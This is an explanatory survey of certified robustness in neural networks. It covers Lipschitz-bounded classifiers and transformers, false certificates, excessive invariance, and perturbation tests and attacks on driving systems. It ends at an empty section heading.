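*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network, and certifies nearly ten times faster. The reliability of its certified radii depends on the accuracy of that approximation. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracies of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. It measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute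 changes, which can be much larger than its Euclidean length, so these radii are not comparable with Euclidean ones.

### Certified accuracy now

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Networks have to be trained for high certified accuracy. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which pushes the network to score that class well above the others.

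Among networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, those of Hu and colleagues have the best results at nearly every radius. The table gives percentages for their largest networks, which have between 256 million and 2 billion parameters. Radii are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column gives the clean-image accuracy of a network without such a bound, which is an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

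| Data set | Clean images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 | Clean images, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – | 75.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 | 76.2 |

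The certified perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by about two thirds of a brightness step, as does a change of length 1 on a 224 × 224 photograph. Rain, glare and changes in lighting alter an image by far more than the certificates cover.

On 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 improved more with width than with depth. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, while networks of equal width reached 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. On the small CIFAR-10 training set, however, a larger network was more accurate on clean images but lost certified accuracy at the larger radii. Adding images from a generative model removed this problem, and the CIFAR rows of the table rely on these extra images. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling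 of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

### Certificates that turn out to be false

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Underestimating the norm by 5% in each of 32 layers would make the radius about five times too large. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

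Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked GloRo, a well-known certification program, and exposed serious flaws that led it to certify one MNIST network as robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded far more often than would be possible if the certification were correct.

Rounding causes a subtler problem because the theorems describe networks that compute with exact real numbers. A rounded network's output changes in small jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates even from a program formally proven correct for exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can make that program falsely certify ordinary test images at standard radii. The remedy keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate limit on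 how much rounding can change the scores for any input within the radius.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Transformers are hard to constrain because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann also blame large inputs and high-dimensional attention modules, and they use a vision model that shifts image features instead of applying attention. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer as robust at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

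Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained language models throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and changed the other parts of the transformer:

- **Skip connections.** In a model with $N$ layers, each skip connection computes $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac{1}{N}g(x)$ instead of $x + g(x)$. This average is 1-Lipschitz if $g$ is.
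- **Attention.** They divide the scores by the length of the key vectors instead of its square root, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as the token vectors stay within a fixed size. The bound uses the root-mean-square change in whichever token changes most.
- **Activation function.** They divide GELU by 1.13, its largest slope.
- **Weights.** An optimiser called Muon makes updates with a known maximum spectral norm. After each update, a method such as the "spectral soft cap" brings large singular values back under a chosen limit. It replaces $\sigma$ with $y = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ and then with $y + \alpha y^3$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this shrinks a singular value of 1 by 2.7% and leaves one of 0.1 almost unchanged.

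A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 had a lower prediction error on Shakespeare's text than a standard baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been well tuned. The results for a 145-million-parameter model on internet text were much worse. The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

| Limit on the weights' norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
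|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its bound is so large because the limit on attention's gain depends on the maximum possible size of the token vectors, which grows from layer to layer. In practice the vectors stayed small, and on one batch of text the largest number inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The bound of $10^{264}$ is therefore almost useless for judging the model's real sensitivity. Limiting the weights did stabilise training, since the same design failed to train without those limits.

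In 2026, researchers applied similar limits to larger language models, mainly to stabilise training. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the spectral norm of each weight matrix at a value that depends on the matrix's shape. This method outperformed the optimisers AdamW and Muon on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 200-layer network. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, some internal values were about 100 times smaller than with AdamW. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) limits singular values in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Limiting each matrix separately does not usefully bound how much the whole model can amplify a change in input, because the limits multiply through the layers and standard attention remains unbounded.

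Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, asked what transformers can represent when the whole network has a bound. They extended the gradient-descent layers to attention. For a token $x$ and a context of tokens $y_j$, their layer computes

$$x - \eta \sum_j P_j\,Ay_j,$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix and the weights $P_j$ are the softmax of the scores $x \cdot Ay_j$. The Jacobian with respect to $x$ is the identity minus $\eta$ times the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under these weights. The covariance made ordinary attention unbounded, but here it is subtracted from the identity. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of any $Ay_j$, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ for every context, however long.

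Some transformers built to limit amplification can provably approximate any function with a single output that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and has a given Lipschitz constant in the context, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how large the network must be or whether training would find them.

### Does a bound have to cost accuracy?

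The results above support the common objection that a network with limited gain must sacrifice accuracy. One reply is that images of different classes are usually far apart compared with the perturbations, so a smooth function can separate them.

For two classes, the reply has a simple proof. Let $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ be the distances from an image $x$ to the nearest known example of each class, and classify by the sign of

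$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_B(x) - d_A(x)\big).$$

Moving $x$ by some distance changes each term by at most that distance, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. If every example of A is at least $2r$ away from every example of B, the function is at least $r$ on A and at most $-r$ on B, so it classifies every example correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table, 0.42, therefore requires a gap of only 0.85. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by 0.2 on average are at least 11 apart. Close pairs and wrongly labelled images would be exceptions but are unlikely to account for a loss of tens of points.

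However, the proof covers only known examples. A new photograph of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a known photograph of a dog than to any known cat, and the classifier in the proof would then mislabel it. A network has to learn a smooth function that also works on new images, which takes more data and more parameters. Consistent with this, more parameters and generated training images raised the clean accuracy of Hu and colleagues' networks on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 92.7%, about two points below the unconstrained network. On ImageNet, a network with 2 billion parameters was still 19 points less accurate than a ResNet-50.

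On ImageNet, raising the required margin from a radius of 0.14 to 1 during training lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. A network that must keep the same decision over a larger distance is also less able to respond to small changes that matter.

For the language model, much of the loss probably comes from how the bound is calculated. Holding the bound at 10 constrains every layer to allow for a worst case that may never occur. The argument about distance between classes also applies poorly to text, because the same words can have several correct continuations, so the classes overlap even without any perturbation.

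## When the output ought to change

Certificates and adversarial training both favour a network that keeps its answer when its input changes slightly, but sometimes the answer ought to change. A few extra strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a street with a distant pedestrian differs from an empty one in very few pixels. Excessive invariance is a network's failure to change its output when the difference between two inputs matters.

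Let $O(x)$ be the label that people would give to input $x$. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's label and leaves $O$ alone. An invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some invariance is unavoidable. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into 10 scores, so at any input there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a small change has, to a first approximation, no effect on any score. This invariance becomes a failure when those directions include changes that people care about.

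### Different images with identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as ImageNet class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, and by searching for such images they produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

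"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) argues that networks can miss changes that ought to alter their output because the usual training loss gives them no reason to use further evidence once a few features predict the label. Jacobsen et al. tested this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 74% of test images without the pixel. A reversible network misclassified 57%, and changing the loss to penalise class information in the outputs its classifier ignores cut this to 35%.

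### How robustness can make the failure worse

A network that gives the same answer to everything has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and no attack can change its output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts from this extreme case and then gives a more realistic one. An MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is robust to most small changes in the pixels, but the rounding can also erase a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4.

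Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on trained networks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST images, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it while limiting how much each pixel could change. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% agreed on a new digit for 37 of the images, and for 88% of the images that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

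The table shows the percentage of the time each network agreed with the people on images whose digit had changed. The first column of results is for a separate attack that altered about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount.

| Network | 26 pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56 | 0 | 16 |
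| Adversarially trained, Euclidean length up to 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design that rounds pixels | 47 | 0 | 8 |

Each figure rests on a few dozen images, and the ordinary network did poorly too, but every robust network did worse than it did.

Networks with proven robustness have the same problem. One was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the old label for images that now show a different digit.

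A limit of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the 8 steps usual for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only data set on which networks could withstand changes that large. But even networks trained against changes below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than an undefended network.

This training can succeed without hurting ordinary accuracy because test images contain regularities that people ignore. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one after changes of up to 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, though at large limits they still agreed less often than the undefended network.

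### Later tests

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial training raised a small MNIST network's accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 100 hand-edited images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 79% on the ordinary adversarial examples and 71% on the hand-edited images, so the conflict depends partly on what the training set contains.

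Language models show the same pattern. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) trained the model BERT, on the task of judging how two sentences relate, to keep its answer when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. The training cut the success rate of these attacks from 36% to 11%. But it raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which succeed when the correct answer changes and the model's answer does not, from 56% to 63%.

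The evidence is less clear for photographs. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned one ImageNet picture into another, removing from each step the part that would lower the network's confidence in the original class. A goose became what people see as a terrier, but a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with almost full confidence. The researchers then averaged the network's confidence in the original class over mixtures of an original picture and two pictures altered this way. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer.

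By another measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 was worse. The largest difference in any one value between its end points and the real target picture averaged 0.046, compared with 0.746 after adversarial training. A picture so close to a terrier but labelled "goose" is also an ordinary adversarial example of a terrier. As Jacobsen and colleagues had noted, which failure it counts as depends on the picture we start from.

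Even changes within the standard limit of 8 brightness steps sometimes alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that defeated their best network, the leader on RobustBench. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images, and 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same label as the network. A network that kept the original label on such images would score higher on the leaderboard but be more excessively invariant. The panel was small, but its estimate that people would reach about 90% accuracy on the attacked test set matched the ceiling that the team had predicted separately from training runs.

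Excessive invariance also occurs in models not trained for this kind of robustness. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five leading models from spring 2025 answered every question about familiar pictures correctly. When an animal had an extra leg or a logo had an extra stripe, the models counted correctly 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

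Newer models vary widely in how well they detect differences between images. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models pairs of images that always differed and asked what had changed. Three small open models chose "no difference" for 51% to 81% of changes in colour cast, noise, texture or lighting. Kimi K2.5 answered correctly on 89% of the same changes, and Grok 4.3 on 41%.

### A pedestrian 100 metres away

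Suppose a car's camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and takes images of 8.3 million pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands 100 m away. In the image, the pedestrian is $2000 \times 1.7/100 = 34$ pixels tall and 10 pixels wide, covering 340 pixels, or 0.004% of the image.

In three colours that is 1,020 values out of 24.9 million. If the pedestrian differs from the road behind by 0.2 in each value, or 51 brightness steps, removing the pedestrian changes the image by a Euclidean length of

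$$0.2 \times \sqrt{1020} \approx 6.4.$$

A change of the same length as the pedestrian's, spread evenly over the whole image, would shift each value by a third of a brightness step. Rounding the values to 256 brightness levels produces an error of length 5.6. Nobody would see sensor noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step, but its length is 19.6, three times that of the pedestrian's change.

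A norm on the whole image adds up the squared changes regardless of where they are, so removing a pedestrian can change the image by the same length as adding invisible noise. A network certified at a radius just above 6.4 for this image would provably give the same answer with and without the pedestrian. A radius small enough to exclude the pedestrian's removal would also exclude the noise.

Measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any value does separate these two cases, because one-step noise almost never moves a value by more than 6 steps. But by this measure, an exposure change that brightens the whole image by 51 steps is as large as the change made by the pedestrian. At dusk, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road by less than 8 steps, which is within the standard limit for attacks.

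The same thing happens in real photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper shows a picture in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry is a change of length 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the whole picture has length 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this must occur in any image collection with small objects, since a small change can cover them.

### Why one Lipschitz constant is not enough

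Safety requires low gain for some changes in the input and high gain for others. A single Lipschitz constant puts the same limit on the gain in every direction, so it cannot by itself describe safe behaviour.

Suppose the network outputs a braking command between 0 and 1, which should go from 0 to 1 when the pedestrian appears. The pedestrian changes the input by a distance of 6.4, so the network needs a gain of at least $1/6.4$, or about 0.16. The sensor noise has length 19.6. To guarantee that no input change of that length moves the command by more than 0.1, the Lipschitz constant must be at most $0.1/19.6$, or about 0.005. Under that limit, the pedestrian could move the command by at most 0.03.

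The second premise is true by definition, but the constant is only an upper limit. For example, a detector could average the 1,020 values where the pedestrian stands, scaled to have a gain of 0.16 in that direction. It would respond fully to the pedestrian, and one-step random noise would typically change its output by only 0.0006. Another network could have the same constant but ignore the pedestrian and respond to a faint pattern in the sky, so the constant does not distinguish the two. Jacobsen and colleagues make the same point about linear maps, where the largest singular value governs oversensitivity, the smallest governs excessive invariance, and in general neither determines the other.

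The conclusion follows, but it does not mean that bounded networks are unsafe. As Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss*, a classifier can meet any bound above zero by rescaling its scores, so the bound alone never stops it from recognising a pedestrian. Requiring a large certified radius can stop it. The bound also restricts networks that output a quantity, such as a braking force, because rescaling that output changes what the car does.

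### Limits that depend on direction

One reply is to allow different amounts of change in different directions. *ANCER* (2021) replaces the ball of certified perturbations with an ellipsoid, the set of all $\delta$ with

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \le r.$$

If $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i^2$, the region extends a distance $r\sigma_i$ along input $i$. *ANCER* compares regions by volume, using the radius $r(\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_n)^{1/n}$. An ellipse that extends 4 units along one input and 0.25 along the other therefore counts the same as a circle of radius 1.

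Such a region could help with the distant pedestrian if it were narrow for pixels where a pedestrian might appear and wide elsewhere. By the figures above, it could include the sensor noise and exclude the pedestrian's removal if the narrow part covered less than about a tenth of the image. This is feasible on a flat road, where people 100 m away appear in a thin band near the horizon. The region would not help with a raindrop in that band, which changes the same pixels by a similar amount. A method that searches for the largest region in which the classifier's decision holds, as *ANCER* does, cannot determine whether that region includes a change that matters.

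### Perturbation sets defined by meaning

Another approach drops the pixel norm and specifies which changes should not affect the output. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator that takes an image and a short list of numbers and produces an altered image, such as the same scene in different light. The perturbation set is everything the generator produces when the list stays within a limit. Networks trained on such sets were certifiably robust to lighting changes and image corruptions, and also did better on unaltered images. The set can include a lighting change that alters the pixels greatly and still exclude the removal of a pedestrian, provided the generator has not learned to remove people.

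*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) keeps the norm but changes the training target. When a perturbation is large enough to change what people see, the network learns to output a blend of its predictions for the clean and altered images, so it does not have to keep predicting the old label.

No simple rule can perfectly separate changes that should alter the output from those that should not. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a distance would let anyone classify every image by comparing it with one labelled example per class, so finding it is as hard as solving the classification task. An imperfect set of allowed changes can still be much better than a ball, but its errors will resemble those of an imperfect classifier.

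### How far apart the classes are

The trade-off would disappear if images of different classes were always much further apart than the perturbations a network has to ignore. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, and 0.737 apart in MNIST. Classes this far apart allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

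However, people can still read some images that lie in the gap between those in a data set. At a limit of 0.3, no two MNIST training images of different digits are close enough to conflict, yet people saw a new digit in 21% of Tramèr and colleagues' altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 images lie well inside the CIFAR-10 gap.

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and proves that any learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family.

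Street scenes also differ less from one another than benchmark photographs do. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ in almost every pixel because they show different scenes. Two frames from the same car, one with the distant pedestrian and one without, can be identical except for 340 pixels.

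## Driverless vehicles

When a network steers a car, each command changes what the camera records next, and so changes the network's later input. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on how it changes the car's path over the following seconds, as well as on how much it changes a single output.

### From the sensor to the wheels

Most automated vehicles run a chain of separate modules, as Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues describe in *STEP* (2025). Perception turns the sensor data into a list of lanes, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

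A change in the sensor data can grow where these modules connect, outside any network. Suppose low sun shifts the measured position of a car ahead by 0.1 m in one frame. If the prediction module calculates the car's speed from the last two frames, taken 0.1 s apart, the speed is wrong by 1 m/s, and a forecast for three seconds ahead is wrong by 3.1 m, a gain of 31.

Cut-offs can amplify a change even more. The perception system usually reports an object only if its detection score reaches a set value. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the object, and the planner receives the same input as on an empty road. This is most likely for faint objects, such as a pedestrian 100 m away who covers only a few hundred pixels. A small change can also flip the planner's choice between options such as yielding and going first.

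An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one network that turns images into a steering command or a path. It does not produce a list of detected objects, so it cannot omit a car from that list, but engineers also have no list to check. Any input change that the network amplifies directly affects the steering.

### Errors that last and errors that cancel

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with its heading off by 1°. Every second it moves sideways by

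$$20 \times \sin 1^\circ \approx 0.35 \text{ m}.$$

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so if it drifts sideways at an average of 0.35 m/s, it crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds.

Now suppose the error is still 1° but points left or right at random in each frame, at 30 frames per second. Each frame moves the car about 0.012 m to one side, and these steps mostly cancel. After three seconds the car is typically 0.11 m off its path, compared with 1.05 m for the steady error, even though the mean squared error of the heading is the same in both cases.

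A car with a constant error in its steering angle moves away from its intended path faster and faster, because its heading keeps changing. If the front wheels point 0.1° off course in a car with 2.8 m between its axles, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 1,600 m. At 20 m/s, it is 0.12 m off its intended straight path after one second and 1.1 m off after three.

These figures assume that nothing corrects the error. In a closed loop, the next image shows the car off-centre and the system steers back. This corrects steering errors but not steady measurement errors. Suppose the controller steers until the measured distance from the lane's centre is zero. If glare shifts every measurement by 0.5 m, the car settles 0.5 m from the centre, and the controller cannot detect the mistake.

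Feedback can also make an error worse. A network that learns to drive by copying human drivers trains on few images taken from the edge of the lane, so its steering may be poor if the car drifts there. Small errors can then compound, as Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*.

### A test of 72 perturbations on a real street

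Most robustness tests for driving use recorded data or a simulator. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) also reports tests on a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. The route was part of a 450 m public street with two-way traffic and three curves. It had no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings, and parked cars took up part of the right-hand side.

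The tests covered two driving systems. One is an end-to-end network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers that turns camera images into steering commands. It was trained on 292,000 images recorded on 150 drives along the same street. The other system uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes. Its perception step uses no neural network, so only the camera results are relevant to network design.

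Lambertenghi and colleagues used software to alter the sensor data before it reached the driving system, with 41 perturbations for the camera and 31 for the LiDAR. They first applied these to a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its output for the clean data. They then applied them live while the car drove at 20 km/h, starting with the strongest level and moving to a weaker one after each failure. Some perturbations took too long to compute live, so the road tests used 36 for the camera and 20 for the LiDAR.

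The table shows some of the camera results. The offline error is the mean squared change in the steering-wheel angle, in squared radians, averaged over five levels of strength.

| Perturbation | Offline error | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start at levels 2 to 5 |
| False colour | 1.76 | Collision at levels 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Steered too little in a curve at levels 3 to 5 |
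| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at level 5 |
| Altered brightness distribution | 0.65 | Completed at level 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too much at levels 3 to 5 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 0.23 | Steered too much at levels 3 to 5 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.10 | Completed at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at level 5 |

Fifteen of the 36 camera perturbations caused a failure at some level. Most of these failures were collisions, erratic steering at the start, or steering too much or too little in a curve, which took the car off its path.

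The LiDAR system failed under 16 of its 20 perturbations, mostly by collision. Simulated fog caused a collision at every level. Random noise added to the whole point cloud caused the only departure from the road on a straight stretch.

### Why mild offline errors did not predict safe driving

The network's offline errors correlated only moderately with its failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56). None of the five perturbation settings with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. Lechner and colleagues found the same mismatch in their road test of neural circuit policies.

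An average hides brief, large errors. All but one of the camera perturbations moved the steering by more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel in at least one frame, including many with small average errors. Squaring the errors also removes their direction, so a score cannot distinguish a steady pull to one side from jitter that cancels out. A recording always shows the street from where the car was during filming, so an early steering mistake never affects the later images.

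The effect of a steering error also depends on where the car is. The camera failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route. The same error might do no harm on a straight stretch but make the car hit a parked vehicle after a curve.

The offline and driving results diverged even more for LiDAR. Thinning out the points removed about a quarter of the objects that the system had detected in the clean recording, yet the car completed the route at the strongest level of thinning. Adding isolated false points removed fewer than 4% of the objects, but the car failed at every level. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections and reappeared during real runs, which may have kept the planner from settling on a stable path. The noise may also have made the system detect objects that were not there, which the offline measure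 would miss because it counts only the real objects that a perturbation hides.

The evidence for any single perturbation is limited. The 119 road runs covered each combination of perturbation and level about once, all on one street with one car. Even without a perturbation, the network deviated from the reference path by an average of 1.18 m on the full route, so some of the failures could be due to chance.

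Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the camera system reacted more abruptly because it maps images directly to steering, while the modular system separates perception from control. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the two systems also used different sensors and only one of them used a neural network to interpret the scene.

### Retraining the same network

The study's clearest evidence about the cause of the failures comes from retraining. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one copy of each training image with a perturbation of random type and strength, then trained the steering network further on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture. They drove the full street three times with each version of the network in each of four real conditions: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops.

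The original network completed one of its 12 runs and the retrained one completed all 12. On a normal day, both networks completed all their runs, and the retrained one deviated less from the reference path, by an average of 1.02 m compared with 1.18 m for the original. Retraining was therefore enough to remove these failures, at least on the street where both networks had learned to drive.

Real raindrops were harder than simulated ones. The original network had completed a shorter part of the street with the strongest simulated raindrops, but with real drops it failed on all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. Training with the simulated perturbations still helped, even though they were poor copies of real weather.

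### Attacks on trajectory predictors

Prediction and planning modules usually work from a list of numbers instead of an image. Mohan and colleagues studied how easily an attacker could mislead a network that receives such a list and outputs the car's own path over the next 20 time steps. They trained the networks on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and ran the networks live on an Audi Q8, but the predictions did not control the car.

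The list, called the state, has 97 numbers:

- four describe the car's own motion (speed, acceleration, turning rate and heading);
- three describe its position in the lane and the lane's curvature;
- 80 describe the ten nearest road users, with eight numbers each;
- ten indicate which of those ten places in the list are in use.

Three networks received this state. The first was a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The second was a four-layer transformer that treated each road user as a token. The third had the same architecture as the first but was trained partly to produce paths that another network could not distinguish from human ones. The comparison therefore covers three training set-ups but only two architectures.

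On clean data, all three predicted the car's final position to within 5 to 8 cm. Mohan and colleagues then searched in ten steps for the most damaging change to the state that moved no number by more than 0.05. The table gives the resulting error in the final position, in metres.

| Network | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
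| Transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| Feedforward, trained to imitate human paths | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

Mohan and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that a network's design strongly influences its stability under attack. The transformer did worst at crossings 1 and 3 and best at crossing 2, and the three averages differ by about 1%. Which network was most accurate on clean data also varied from crossing to crossing.

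### One perturbation size for different units

The size of these errors is hard to interpret because the attack applied the same limit of 0.05 to every number in the state, whatever its unit. The limit is 5 cm for another car's position in metres, which is less than most sensors can measure, and 2.9° for an angle in radians. It has no physical meaning for the number that identifies a road user as a car or a pedestrian, since there is nothing between the two.

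The problem is worst for lane curvature. In the usual unit, a curvature of 0.05 per metre is a bend with a 20 m radius, so the attack could make the input describe a tight corner instead of a straight road. A car that followed this bend at 10 m/s for two seconds would end up almost 10 m from where it would have been on the straight road. A network that responded correctly to the altered input could therefore produce an "error" larger than any in the table. Mohan and colleagues did not test which of the 97 numbers the attack relied on, so the share of the error due to curvature is unknown.

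The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the positions were in kilometres, the same limit would let the attacker move another car by 50 m. A better test would set a separate limit for each number, based on its sensor's typical error.

Schumann and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the attack in metres. The attacker can alter a vehicle's recorded movements by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m and must keep them physically plausible. They tested several published predictors on traffic at German roundabouts. For each vehicle, they measured the average distance between the true path and the best of six predicted paths.

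Under attacks limited to 1 m, the error of the ADAPT model rose by 34%, from 1.74 to 2.32 m. The errors of two other models rose much more, from 1.65 to 14.49 m for AutoBot and from 1.36 to 10.23 m for Wayformer. Schumann and colleagues attribute ADAPT's stability to its architecture. They also found that some models lost less accuracy under attack when trained on a larger and more varied data set, although these models were less accurate to begin with.

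The large increases may not measure sensitivity to the attack. AutoBot's error was between 14.47 and 14.50 m at all three limits, even when the attack targeted a different model. The effect of an attack that exploits a particular weakness should grow with the attack's size and depend on its target. The processing of the altered data, which also smooths the paths, may have disrupted these models by itself.

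### Garbled instructions to a driving model

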